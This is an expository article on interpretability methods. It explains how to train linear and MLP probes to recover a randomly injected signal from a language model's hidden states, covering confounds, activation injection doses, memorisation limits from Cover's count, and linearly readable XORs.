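# Probing a model's hidden states for an injected random signal

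## What a probe is, and why inject a random signal

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from a neural network's internal activity. With language models, the property usually concerns the text, such as whether it is angry, whether it contains a lie, or whether it sets a programming task that the model will get right. If the probe predicts well, that is some evidence that the information was available at the point in the network where the activity was recorded.

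One variant of the method replaces the property with a random signal. The experimenter picks a value at random, inserts it into the model's input, activations or training data, and trains a probe to recover it. A random value is useful because the experimenter knows how it was picked and where it was inserted, and so knows how often a guess would be right and which parts of the model can hold it.

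### Hidden states and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The model's layers then revise these vectors in sequence. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026) lists Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, as having 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per vector. A passage of 80 tokens therefore produces 80 × 32 = 2,560 hidden states, and a researcher can train a probe on any of them.

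Almost all current language models are transformers, whose layers have two parts. The attention part brings in information from other token positions. The other part, a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector that is already there. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, lightly simplified, a layer that receives the states h computes

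h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′),

and passes h″ to the next layer. The residual stream is this running vector at each position, to which every layer adds. Because layers add and do not overwrite, a trace that enters the stream early can survive to much later layers unless something cancels it. This is one reason why probes usually read the residual stream. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, compared the two places directly: in the middle layers, probes for the identity of a word scored roughly 0.6 to 0.9 on the residual stream and 0.2 to 0.4 on the output of attention alone.

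In models that write text from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, and the whole design of the test depends on this. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the causal mask, which the model adds to its attention scores so that later tokens get no weight. Since the MLP never mixes positions either, the hidden state at position 30 depends only on tokens 1 to 30 at every layer.

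*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) uses the mask to reconstruct a prompt from its hidden states. The first state depends only on the first token, so one can try every token in the vocabulary until the state matches, then move on to the second token, and so on. The paper also proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different states at the last token. In the strict mathematical sense, then, a hidden state nearly always contains the whole text up to that point. A probe measures only whether a simple rule, the same for every passage, can extract a particular item from the state.

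### Two kinds of probe

The linear probe goes back to Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, who used it on image classifiers. It computes

softmax(Wh + b),

where h is the hidden state, W is a table of weights with one row for each possible label, and b holds one constant per label. Wh + b gives every label a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the label with the highest probability is the prediction. Training adjusts W and b until the right labels get high probabilities on a set of examples. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout; Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which take a reading without disturbing the thing they measure. They also noticed that deeper layers, which cannot contain more information about the input than the layers before them, nevertheless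 served linear classifiers better. The information had become easier to use.

A linear probe can only weigh the numbers in h and add them up. Suppose that a hidden state records two bits, each along its own direction. A linear probe can recover either bit, but it cannot learn to tell whether the two are equal, because no weighted sum separates 00 and 11 from 01 and 10. A probe with one hidden layer can:

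softmax(W₂ ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂).

Here W₁ and b₁ produce a list of intermediate values, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and W₂ and b₂ turn the result into label scores. Li and Subramani ran both a linear probe and an MLP probe of this form, with 64 intermediate values, on 25 models. The MLP probe often scored a little higher on word identity, but part of the gain seemed to come from memorisation. They judged this by selectivity, which is accuracy on real labels minus accuracy on a control task with random labels.

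The experimenter trains either probe on some of the hidden states and tests it on others held out from training. Accuracy is the share of held-out states for which the probe's prediction is correct. Studies with two classes often instead report the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

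### What comes along with a natural label

Sentiment is a typical target. *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) trained probes on the hidden layers of Llama models and found sentiment most concentrated in the middle layers. The probes detected sentiment up to 14% better than prompting did. This is a good result for building a sentiment detector that needs little compute, but it is weaker as evidence that the model represents sentiment, because positive and negative texts also differ in many other ways.

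Topic can correlate with a text's sentiment label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) paid people to rewrite film reviews so that the verdict flipped and as little else as possible changed. A recurrent network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of other originals correctly but only 55.7% of the rewritten ones, slightly better than chance. It had relied on features such as the film's genre, which the rewriting left unchanged. Length can also correlate with the label. In the prompts that *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) examined, negative texts averaged 12.70 tokens, neutral ones 15.70 and positive ones 9.80, so a probe that detected only length would beat guessing.

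Researchers can check whether a probe relies on a correlate of its target only once they have thought of that correlate. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which probed for specious methodology in sources, reports that a classifier given only the prompt's length reached an AUC of 0.81. When the direction that tracked length was removed from the hidden states, the real probe's AUC across subject domains fell from 0.92 to 0.79, so length explained only part of its success. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports stronger evidence, with an AUC of 0.842 after the same kind of correction, compared with 0.657 for length alone. Wording also sometimes matters less than a sceptic would expect. To test whether emotion probes detect grief or just the word "devastated", Keeman wrote vignettes without any emotion words. The probes still separated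 emotional texts from neutral ones perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, and were only 1 to 7% worse at naming which of eight emotions was present.

A probe can learn a correlate that nobody thought to control for. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) studied probes meant to detect whether a model "knows" it is taking a test. She trained a probe on benchmark questions and ordinary user requests, matched for length, and then tested it on user requests rewritten in the layout of a benchmark. The probe classed 94.5% of them as tests because it had learned the layout, which matching for length did not control for. When she trained a new probe on data in which layout and purpose varied independently, the error fell to 7.2%.

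A probe can use such correlates even when the property itself is plainly legible in the hidden state. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved this for a case where the features that the property causes suffice for 100% accuracy. When several boundaries classify perfectly, training tends towards the one with the widest margin, that is, the largest gap to the nearest examples. If a correlated feature pushes those examples further apart, giving it some weight widens the gap, so the probe ends up using it even though accuracy doesn't improve.

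### Drawing the label by lot

Randomisation removes the need to list possible confounds. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) makes this point about the related problem of telling from hidden states whether a model has already seen a benchmark's questions. It requires that an analyst who knows only an item's text cannot guess the item's group better than chance. A specially written counterpart to the benchmark, or held-out text from the same source, can approximate this, but only a random division of a single pool before training satisfies it exactly. Braun notes that most analysts cannot make this division because they do not control training, whereas an experimenter who injects the signal controls the random assignment.

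Call the text that receives the signal the carrier, C, and the injected value the signal value, Y. If the draw ignores the text and there are 64 possible values, then

P(Y = y | C = c) = 1/64 for every value y and every carrier c.

Length, topic, sentiment and layout are all properties of c, so none of them helps predict Y, and neither does any other property of c that the experimenter hasn't considered. Any systematic difference between the hidden states for different signal values must therefore come from the injection.

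In a finite sample, the values can still correlate with the text by chance. The passages assigned one value may include more than their share about football, and by the margin argument above, the probe may well give that topic some weight. But held-out passages were also assigned values at random, so the correlation does not carry over to them, and relying on it can only lower the probe's accuracy there.

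The injected signal is artificial, so recovering its random bits with a probe does not show whether the model represents something like sentiment. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) notes a similar limitation of its own injections, which differ from anything that arises when a model processes text undisturbed. The method is suited to testing whether information that enters at one place reaches another in a form that a simple classifier can use.

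### The running example

The calculations in later sections all use the same imaginary experiment, with 1,920 passages of 80 tokens each and a model with hidden states of width 4,096. In every passage, the experimenter writes six random bits as six separate tokens at positions 41 to 46. The other 74 tokens are ordinary text and form the carrier. Six bits make 2⁶ = 64 possible codes, such as 011010. The experimenter shuffles a list that contains each code 30 times and assigns one entry to each passage, so every passage is equally likely to get any code, whatever its text.

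A single probe can predict the code by choosing among 64 labels, in which case W has 64 rows of 4,096 weights and a blind guess is right about 1.6% of the time. Or the experimenter can train six separate probes, one per bit, each with a guessing rate of 50%. The chance level of the whole procedure can differ a little from these figures, for instance because the draws are not independent when each code is used exactly 30 times. In a related experiment on natural content, *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained one probe for each position in a short sequence of numbers, so the correct output of the second probe for the sequence 2 1 7 5 10 5 was 1. The probes were nearly perfect on simple recurrent networks and worse at some positions in more elaborate ones.

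The main readout is at position 60, in a layer that the experimenter fixes in advance. The token there belongs to the carrier and comes 14 places after the last bit, so the code can affect this hidden state only through attention, in one or more layers. The pre-signal readout is at position 30 in the same layer, 11 places before the first bit. Because of the causal mask, the hidden state there is the same whichever code follows. A probe trained on it should do no better than guessing, and if it does better, there is an error in the experiment.

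Now suppose that the probe at position 60 names the right code 20% of the time, almost 13 times the rate of guessing. Random labels have taken the carrier out of the explanation, but the score can still mislead in four ways:

- The probe memorises. With 4,096 numbers to work from, it may fit the codes of its training passages like a lookup table, and a score that includes those passages is then worthless. Alain and Bengio already warned that a probe which can fit random labels makes the measurement meaningless.
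- The split leaks. If the same passage with the same code turns up in both the training set and the test set, the probe only has to recognise the passage.
- Chance is set wrong. An experimenter who tries all 32 layers of a model like Llama-3-8B and reports the best one should not compare that score with 1 in 64.
- The signal is present but unused. The code may sit in the hidden state without any effect on what the model goes on to write.

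Rubin and colleagues observed a wide gap of this last kind. They added a vector to the hidden states of one of nine sentences and asked the model which sentence it was. In half of the trials, the vector had a random direction. At an early stage of the model's training, a linear probe picked the right sentence 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answer was right 11.1% of the time, the rate expected from guessing.

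## How the signal is injected

An experimenter can put a random signal into a model's input text, its activations, or its training data. This choice determines which hidden states can carry the signal. Random tokens in the text affect their own positions and later ones, at every layer. A vector added at layer 6 also affects its own position and later ones, but only from that layer on. A signal in the training data can affect every hidden state the model produces.

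### Random tokens in the text

The running example uses the simplest method, writing the signal into the text and running the model as usual. Ordinary input could produce any of the resulting hidden states. The other common method, adding a vector to the hidden states, can produce states that ordinary input could not.

The readout position should come after the signal. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026), the prompts contained number sequences whose last number always fell on the 57th token. Linear probes trained at that token could recover the number, though less and less well in deeper layers. But in early layers, a hidden state is still little more than its own token's vector, so a probe can easily recover the token from it. The running example avoids this problem by placing the readout at position 60.

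A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, may merge neighbouring digits into one token or attach a digit to the preceding space. If the experimenter inserts characters into a passage and tokenises the result, the neighbouring carrier tokens can change with the code, which can spoil the design. Rubin and colleagues avoided a similar problem by appending filler text to their prompts as token IDs, the numbers that stand for tokens, without tokenising the combined text again. In the running example, the experimenter can choose two symbols that are each a single token and insert their IDs directly.

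The signal must also have the same length whatever its value. Suppose that the experimenter wrote each code as a decimal number from 0 to 63, with one token per digit. Ten codes would take one token and 54 would take two, and in the second case every later token would move along by one place. A probe that detected only this shift would know which of the two groups the code was in, and could guess within the group. It would be right in

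10/64 × 1/10 + 54/64 × 1/54 = 2/64

of passages, twice the rate of blind guessing, without any information about the digits themselves.

### A vector added to the activations

An experimenter can also leave the text unchanged and add a vector to the hidden states of some tokens after a given layer, then let the remaining layers run. Researchers first used this technique, called activation steering, to change what models write. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used it to test whether models can report on their own internal states, and named the procedure concept injection. Lindsey recorded a model's activations on the prompt "Tell me about {word}", subtracted the average for other words, and added the difference to the model's activations while asking it whether it detected an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected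 and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Across 100 trials without an injection, none of the production models claimed to detect one.

A concept vector already means something to the model, so adding "bread" makes the model more likely to write about bread whether or not it has detected anything. A random direction avoids this problem. The rule for adding one, which Rubin and colleagues used in their nine-sentence experiment, is

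h ← h + α·r·v.

Here v is a unit vector (length 1), r is the typical norm (length) of the hidden states at that layer, and α is the dose. A random v comes from drawing each of its 5,120 entries from a normal distribution and dividing the resulting vector by its length, which makes every direction equally likely. The added vector is as long as a typical hidden state at α = 1 and four times as long at α = 4.

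The injection changes the hidden state substantially. In a space of thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given hidden state. By Pythagoras, the altered state has a length of about r√(1 + α²), and the cosine of the angle between the old and new states is 1/√(1 + α²). This cosine is 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.24 at α = 4, the dose in Rubin and colleagues' main comparison.

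### Calibrating the dose

The rule includes r because the length of hidden states varies so much. It changes with depth and architecture (*How Far Can You Steer?*, 2026) and grows with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). It also depends on the storage format. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) gives a typical norm of about 430 for a Qwen model compressed to four bits per weight and about 50 for uncompressed models. Adding a vector of length 60 in the compressed model is therefore about the same relative change as adding one of length 7 in an uncompressed model, since 60/430 and 7/50 are both about 0.14. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately left each concept vector at its original length, without this correction, so the same coefficient produced injections of different strengths for different concepts.

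To find r, the experimenter runs the model on text without an injection and measures the norms at the chosen layer. Rubin and colleagues took the median over the tokens of nine sentences. The median is safer than the mean because a few tokens can have extreme norms. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that in Llama and Qwen models, the first token of a prompt can have a disproportionately large norm. If 79 tokens had a norm of 10 and the first had a norm of 1,000, the mean would be 22.4 and the median still 10. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead scales the vector by each token's own norm. This keeps the injection the same size relative to every token, but it makes the vector's length depend on the carrier, which a fixed r avoids.

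With r in hand, one can convert coefficients from other studies. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025), in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, showed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct ten numbered sentences, added a concept vector to the tokens of one of them, and had the model complete a reply saying which sentence it was. With a coefficient of 5 on a unit vector at layer 2, the model was right 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Rubin and colleagues ran the same model on 40 neutral sentences and measured a median norm of 2.464 at that layer. A coefficient of 5 equals α·r, so

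α = 5 / 2.464 ≈ 2.03,

and the injected vector was about twice as long as a typical hidden state. Without the conversion, a coefficient of 5 looks like a stronger intervention than Rubin and colleagues' α = 4, when it is really about half as strong.

Equal doses can still disturb two networks differently, because the dose measures only the length of the added vector, while the effect also depends on what later layers do with its direction. Lindsey found that the model didn't report any injected random vectors until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. Concept vectors worked best at strengths 2 and 4. The effect also depends on the layer. At α = 4, the finished base version of Rubin and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model named the altered sentence 89.6% of the time after an injection at layer 0 and 37.7% of the time after one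 at layer 6. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn against assuming that the same α causes the same disruption at different stages of training.

A more direct measure compares the model's output with and without the injection. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) used the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they differ more. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a strong injection at the final layer changed the most likely next token in 95% of examples. Injections at better-chosen layers raised the probability of the correct answer 2.5 to 3.0 times as much for the same divergence. An experimenter comparing two models could match them on this measure instead of on α, or at least report both.

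### A signal in the training data

A signal injected through training is stored in the model's weights. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used sets of three variants of the same base model, each with a different secret word: moon, ship or snow. The paper translated the variants' hidden states into short English explanations and counted how often these named the word. For one base model, the explanations named the right word at 21% of positions in the user's message, before the model had written anything. Explanations named one of the other variants' words at most 1.9% of the time. The prompts were identical for all three variants, so the difference must have come from the weights.

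In this design, no token position comes before the signal, because the weights affect the hidden states from the first token. The natural control is another variant reading the same text. But a probe trained to tell the three variants apart could succeed even if the hidden states held no trace of the word, since separate training runs also differ in other ways. To rule this out, the experimenter would need several runs per word, with the word chosen at random for each run. This problem doesn't affect the English explanations, because they must name the word.

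Varying the signal within one training run takes less compute than varying it between runs. The experimenter assigns a feature to examples at random, so that it is useless for the task, then trains a probe to test whether the hidden states encode the feature anyway. Each example has its own label, so a single model provides thousands of trials.

### What the label can be

A single injection into a model's activations can be labeled by which vector the experimenter added, where they added it, how strongly, or what kind of disturbance it was. A probe may predict one of these labels correctly and fail to predict another.

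Which of them the experimenter can ask depends on how the vectors are drawn. Suppose that every trial gets a fresh random direction. The label "which vector" then has as many values as there are trials, each with a single example. A softmax probe learns each label's weights from training examples with that label, so it has none for a direction that first appears in the test set. It cannot predict the vector's identity even if the hidden state preserves the vector perfectly. (A regression that outputs a whole vector instead of choosing a label could get round this, but it is a different kind of probe.)

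The label "which sentence" doesn't have this problem, because the same nine sentence positions recur throughout training and testing. But the probe can't rely on one fixed direction for each position, since the random vectors added there average to roughly zero. It has to use something that injections in different directions have in common, such as a change in how much later tokens attend to the altered sentence. This seems to lower accuracy only slightly. With an injection at layer 6 and α = 4, Rubin and colleagues' probe found the right sentence in 86.1% of trials with concept vectors and 80.2% with random ones.

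With a fixed codebook, the experimenter draws, say, 64 random directions once, numbers them, and reuses them throughout. Over 1,920 trials, each direction appears 30 times, like each code in the running example, and the probe can learn to predict the direction's number as well as its location.

The injected signal's identity is almost trivial to recover at the injection site. With hidden states of width 4,096, the overlap between a random unit vector and a hidden state of length r has a standard deviation of about r/√4096 = r/64. Injecting the vector at dose α adds α·r to that overlap, so even a dose of 0.1 moves it by 6.4 standard deviations. A linear probe could then identify the signal without the model doing anything. A readout at a later, uninjected token is more informative because the model has to carry the signal there.

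In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected concept vectors from a fixed list of 821 into two large open models and asked whether they detected an injection and, if so, of what concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9%. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple". A probe might well identify the concept more accurately than the model's own reports do, but these results show why detecting or locating a disturbance should not count as evidence that the signal's content has survived.

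### Dropout against Gaussian noise

Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026), in *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, tested three of these labels with disturbances that have no content. They worked with eight open models of 8 to 36 billion parameters at LawZero, an AI research organisation. At every token of a target sentence and in every layer, they altered the outputs of the attention and MLP parts in one of two ways:

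- Dropout set each entry to zero with probability p and divided the remaining ones by 1 − p.
- Gaussian noise added to each entry a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.

Neither dropout nor noise changes an entry's value on average. Dropout with probability p gives an entry x a standard deviation of |x|√(p/(1 − p)), so it changes large entries more and leaves zeros unchanged, whereas noise changes all entries by similar amounts.

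The researchers first tested whether each model could locate a disturbance, by disturbing one of two sentences and asking the model which one it was. Without a disturbance, accuracy was at chance, apart from one model that often answered "neither". With a strong enough disturbance, every model reached about 80% or more, and most reached 100%. To check that the disturbance did not make the model choose the altered sentence whatever the question, they also asked easy questions about the sentences' topics. They used the two tests to set a working range for each model, from the highest strength at which location accuracy stayed at chance to the highest strength at which accuracy on the easy questions stayed at 95% or above.

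| Model | Dropout rate p | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.10–0.52 | 0.001–0.004 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.06–0.46 | 0.003–0.010 |
| Olmo3.1-32B | 0.26–0.66 | 0.02–0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.18–0.54 | 0.10–0.22 |

The dropout ranges overlap, but the lowest noise level that Qwen3-32B could detect was 25 times the highest that Mistral-Small-24B could tolerate. This is probably partly because dropout scales with the activations and raw σ does not. The injection rule solves this problem with r. The working range offers another way to match doses across models, based on what each can withstand.

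Labeling a single sentence as disturbed or not was harder for some models. Without a disturbance, no model answered "yes" more than 12.6% of the time. At the highest disturbance strength, most models answered "yes" at least 66% of the time for dropout and at least 95.9% for noise. Olmo3.1-32B rarely answered "yes" at all, although it could locate disturbances well.

Naming the kind of disturbance was much harder. Qwen3-32B answered "dropout" nearly every time, so as the strength rose from the bottom of the range to the top, its accuracy went from 95.8% to 99.0% on dropout trials and from 4.4% to 14.5% on noise trials. Its average accuracy over the two kinds rose only from 50.1% to 56.8%. The effect was clearer with the words "masking" and "jitter", between which the model had little prior preference. With those words, it identified noise 86.7% of the time at the top of the range. None of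 the unrelated control word pairs produced the same pattern. Most models also improved when the prompt included labelled examples, and three exceeded 75% accuracy on average.

The study relied on the models' answers and trained no probe to tell the two disturbances apart. Fornasiere and colleagues expect a simple probe would distinguish them easily. This is plausible for a probe that can measure spread, but the two disturbances have the same mean, so the task might be harder for a linear probe than they suggest.

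### Drawing the values

Any label's values must be independent of the carriers. The safest way to ensure this is to fix the list of values and shuffle it before assigning carriers. Rubin and colleagues balanced and shuffled the target positions before they sampled any passages.

Without the shuffle, the codes can depend on the content of the passages. Suppose the 1,920 passages come from a file with 960 news reports followed by 960 pieces of fiction, and the experimenter assigns the codes in numerical order. All the news reports then get codes that start with 0, and all the fiction gets codes that start with 1. A probe that detects genre would predict the first bit perfectly, even at position 30, where the code has not yet appeared. Discarding trials afterwards can reintroduce this dependence. For example, the experimenter might drop trials in which the injection made the model's output incoherent,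 and some vectors might do this more often than others. The experimenter should therefore apply any rule for excluding passages before assigning the codes.

Each value should also occur equally often. Otherwise a probe can beat 1 in 64 by always predicting the most common one. In an early experiment, Hahami and colleagues asked the model to classify an injection as weak, moderate, strong or very strong, and reported up to 70% accuracy against a chance level of 25%. The 70% came from a single setting in which the coefficient was always 9, so the right answer was always "moderate". A model that favoured that word would have scored well without detecting anything. Over all settings, the success rate was 18.3%. In a revised version of the study, they gave the model two sentences with injections of different strengths and asked which injection was stronger. This is a better test because either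 answer can be correct.

### How the trace fades

Since layers only add to the residual stream, one might expect an injected vector to stay there. Hahami and colleagues tested this by running the model with and without the injection and comparing the hidden states layer by layer. They used three measures: the cosine similarity between the two states, the ratio of their norms, and the projection of their difference onto the injected direction,

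(h_injected − h_clean)·v / ‖v‖.

The cosine similarity returned towards 1 over the following layers, and the projection decayed roughly exponentially. Hahami and colleagues conclude that the network actively removes the disturbance.

The cosine similarity alone would not justify this conclusion. At a dose of 2.03, it starts at about 0.44. If later layers added the same vector to both states until they were ten times as long, the similarity would rise to 0.98 even though the injected vector was fully intact. The projection is better evidence because it measures an absolute length, which can shrink only if later layers add something that opposes v. But it covers only one direction, so it would not show whether later layers had converted the signal into other directions or attention had copied it to other tokens.

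Hahami and colleagues' other measurements suggest that this happens. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, they checked which sentence gained the most attention from the final token. In layer 3, it was the altered sentence in every trial for all 32 attention heads, the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. In layers 20 to 31, the average fell to 37%, still above the 20% expected from guessing. They also applied the model's output step directly to the final token's hidden state. The top-scoring sentence was the right one in 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% by layer 12 and 72% by layer 20. The location therefore became easier to read at the final token even as the vector itself faded.

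## How much a linear or MLP probe can fit by itself

In the running example, the experimenter trains the probe on 1,440 of the 1,920 passages and tests it on the other 480. Each hidden state has 4,096 numbers, so a linear probe has almost three times as many weights per label as it has training passages. It can therefore fit any codes on the training passages, even codes that left no trace in the hidden states.

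### Cover's count

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of dividing N points into two classes a linear rule can reproduce. In d dimensions, with a boundary that passes through the origin, the number is

C(N, d) = 2 × [(N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d−1)].

The formula assumes that the points are in general position. *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) defines this to mean that any set of d or fewer points is linearly independent, so no point in the set is a weighted sum of the others. The constant b in a linear probe lets the boundary move away from the origin and counts as one extra dimension.

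For four points in a plane and a linear probe with a constant term, d is 3, so the probe can fit 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 possible labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, written as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the two labellings it cannot fit are XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the bits is 1, and its opposite.

*Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) notes that if N is no larger than d, the sum includes every binomial coefficient and the count becomes 2^N, the number of possible labellings. The running example has N = 1,440 and d = 4,096, so a linear probe for one bit can reproduce all 2^1,440 ways of assigning that bit to the training passages.

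The same is true of the 64-label probe. If the 1,440 states are linearly independent, the equations Wh = t have a solution for any choice of target scores t. For example, the probe could give the assigned code a score of exactly 1 and the other 63 codes a score of 0 in every training passage. This would work just as well at position 30, where the code has not yet appeared, as at position 60, so a training accuracy of 100% is not evidence of a signal.

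### Fewer dimensions, penalties and more data

A linear probe may be able to fit fewer labellings of real hidden states than of points in general position. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, point out that data concentrated on low-dimensional structures are usually not in general position. They prove that if N points span only r dimensions, a linear rule can reproduce at most C(N, r) labellings, however many coordinates the vectors have.

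An experimenter can impose such a limit by keeping only the p directions along which the training states vary most. The table shows the effect on a one-bit probe with no bias term, trained on N = 1,440 states with coin flips as labels. The last column is for a probe fitted by least squares. If no small group of states dominates the fit, such a probe's training accuracy is roughly Φ(√(p/(N − p))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

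| Dimensions kept | Labellings it can fit perfectly | Training accuracy on coin flips |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | all | 100% |
| 720 | half | 84% |
| 650 | about 1 in 9,000 | 82% |
| 500 | fewer than 1 in 10³⁰ | 77% |
| 64 | practically none | 59% |

Perfect fits disappear abruptly once there are more than two states per dimension, but partial memorisation declines gradually as that ratio grows. Even with 64 dimensions, the probe scores above 50% on its own training data when there is no signal.

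Reducing the number of dimensions can also remove the signal. At position 60, most of the variation between hidden states presumably comes from the carrier text, and very little may come from a code that attention has carried over from earlier tokens. Keeping only the 64 directions with the most variation might then discard the code entirely.

A penalty on large weights is a gentler restriction. Li and Subramani used ridge regression for their linear probe, which has the solution

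W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY,

where the rows of X are the training states, the rows of Y mark the correct labels and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty multiplies the fit along each principal direction of X by s²/(s² + λ), where s² measures how much the training states vary along it. A direction with s² = 100λ keeps 99% of its fit, and one with s² = λ/100 keeps 1%. Ridge regression does not make any labelling impossible, since halving all the weights and constants leaves the predictions the same. It changes which solution the training finds, and it disfavours solutions that depend on tiny differences between states. A weak signal can consist of just such differences, so the experimenter should choose λ by trying several values on part of the training data.

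Another common restriction limits the rank of W by writing it as a product LR. With rank 10, R reduces each state to 10 numbers and L computes the 64 scores from those, which cuts the number of weights from 262,144 to 41,600. But low rank limits memorisation only when there are more states than dimensions, and here there are only 1,440 states. Even at rank 2, R can map each training state to one of 64 points on a circle, according to its assigned code, and L can then recover the code from that point.

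More data is the most dependable remedy, and it is easier to get for an injected signal than for a natural label, because the experimenter needs no annotators, only more passages and more runs of the model. With 40,960 training states, ten per dimension, a least-squares probe's training accuracy on coin flips falls to about 63%. It is still worth keeping the penalty while adding data, because unpenalised least-squares probes tend to do worst on new states when there are about as many training states as dimensions.

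### What an MLP adds

Take the parity of the first two injected bits, which is another name for their XOR. With two intermediate values, an MLP can compute it as

ReLU(b₁ + b₂) − 2 × ReLU(b₁ + b₂ − 1).

This gives 0 when both bits are 0, 1 when one of them is 1, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are 1. If the state holds each bit only along its own direction, a linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right, an accuracy of 75%.

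Suppose, more generally, that the state at position 60 held the six bits in this way and nothing else. The 64 codes would sit at the corners of a six-dimensional cube. There are 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) ways to assign a 0 or a 1 to each code. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) gives a bound that extends Cover's count to any set of points and allows for the probe's constant term. The bound implies that a linear probe can fit at most 151,223,522 of these assignments, fewer than one in 100 billion. An MLP with 64 intermediate values, the width Li and Subramani used, could fit all 2⁶⁴, because each intermediate value can respond to a different code and the output layer can attach any label to it.

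A linear probe could still identify all 64 codes perfectly in this case, because a flat boundary can separate any one corner of a cube from the rest. So a linear probe that identifies the code may still fail on every parity.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to these differences. For 64 labels, the linear probe has 262,208 weights and biases and the MLP has 266,368, only 1.6% more.

If an MLP probe recovers the parity of two bits, it may have combined the bits itself, so the result shows only that both were available in the hidden states. Two linear probes, one per bit, could show the same thing if the experimenter took the XOR of their outputs. If each probe was right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, the XOR would be right 82% of the time.

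### XORs that linear probes recover anyway

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reported that linear probes can recover an XOR that the model has no obvious reason to compute. The experimenter took true and false statements about cities, half of them containing "not", and put "Alice:" in front of some and "Bob:" in front of the rest. Linear probes on the hidden state at the final full stop, in layer 14 of LLaMA-2-13B, classified held-out statements almost perfectly by whether exactly one of "Alice" and "not" was present. The result was the same for texts that ended in "true" or "false" followed by "banana" or "shed".

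The post's author had set out to prove that this would not happen. An early attempt to replicate the finding on a different model, with the sentiment of product reviews as one of the features, reached only 75% accuracy, which a probe can achieve even if the state doesn't encode the XOR. So the finding probably doesn't hold for every pair of features, but it undermines the assumption that a linear probe can recover only simple features.

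The post and the comments under it considered several explanations:

- *Chance.* Many layers of arbitrary nonlinear processing might happen to leave some direction that tracks the XOR. But when the author shuffled the model's weights, probes could still recover the individual features and no longer beat 75% on the XOR. A commenter's toy networks with random weights produced XORs only when the input contained many copies of each feature.
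- *Interference.* The model may write "Alice" into the state slightly differently when "not" is present, for instance because the same attention heads help to carry both. A consistent difference of this kind would be enough for a probe.
- *Preparation.* Early layers cannot know what later layers will need, so a model might benefit from computing many combinations in advance.

Later work on small networks adds a fourth explanation, in which XORs are a by-product of other logical operations. Since XOR equals b₁ + b₂ − 2 × (b₁ AND b₂), a linear probe can read the XOR of two bits from any state where it can read both bits and their AND. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) proved that a single ReLU layer can make the ANDs of all pairs of features linearly readable with far fewer neurons than pairs, if only a few features are active at once. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed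 Computation*, then trained such a layer, with 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs of 100 inputs. The layer learned a simple solution in which every neuron gives each input one of two weights, one positive and one negative.

With typical values of 0.1 and −0.25 and a constant of 0.05, the neurons fall into four types for any pair of inputs, according to the signs of their two weights. Leaving aside the other inputs, which add noise, their outputs are:

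| b₁, b₂ | + + | + − | − + | − − |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

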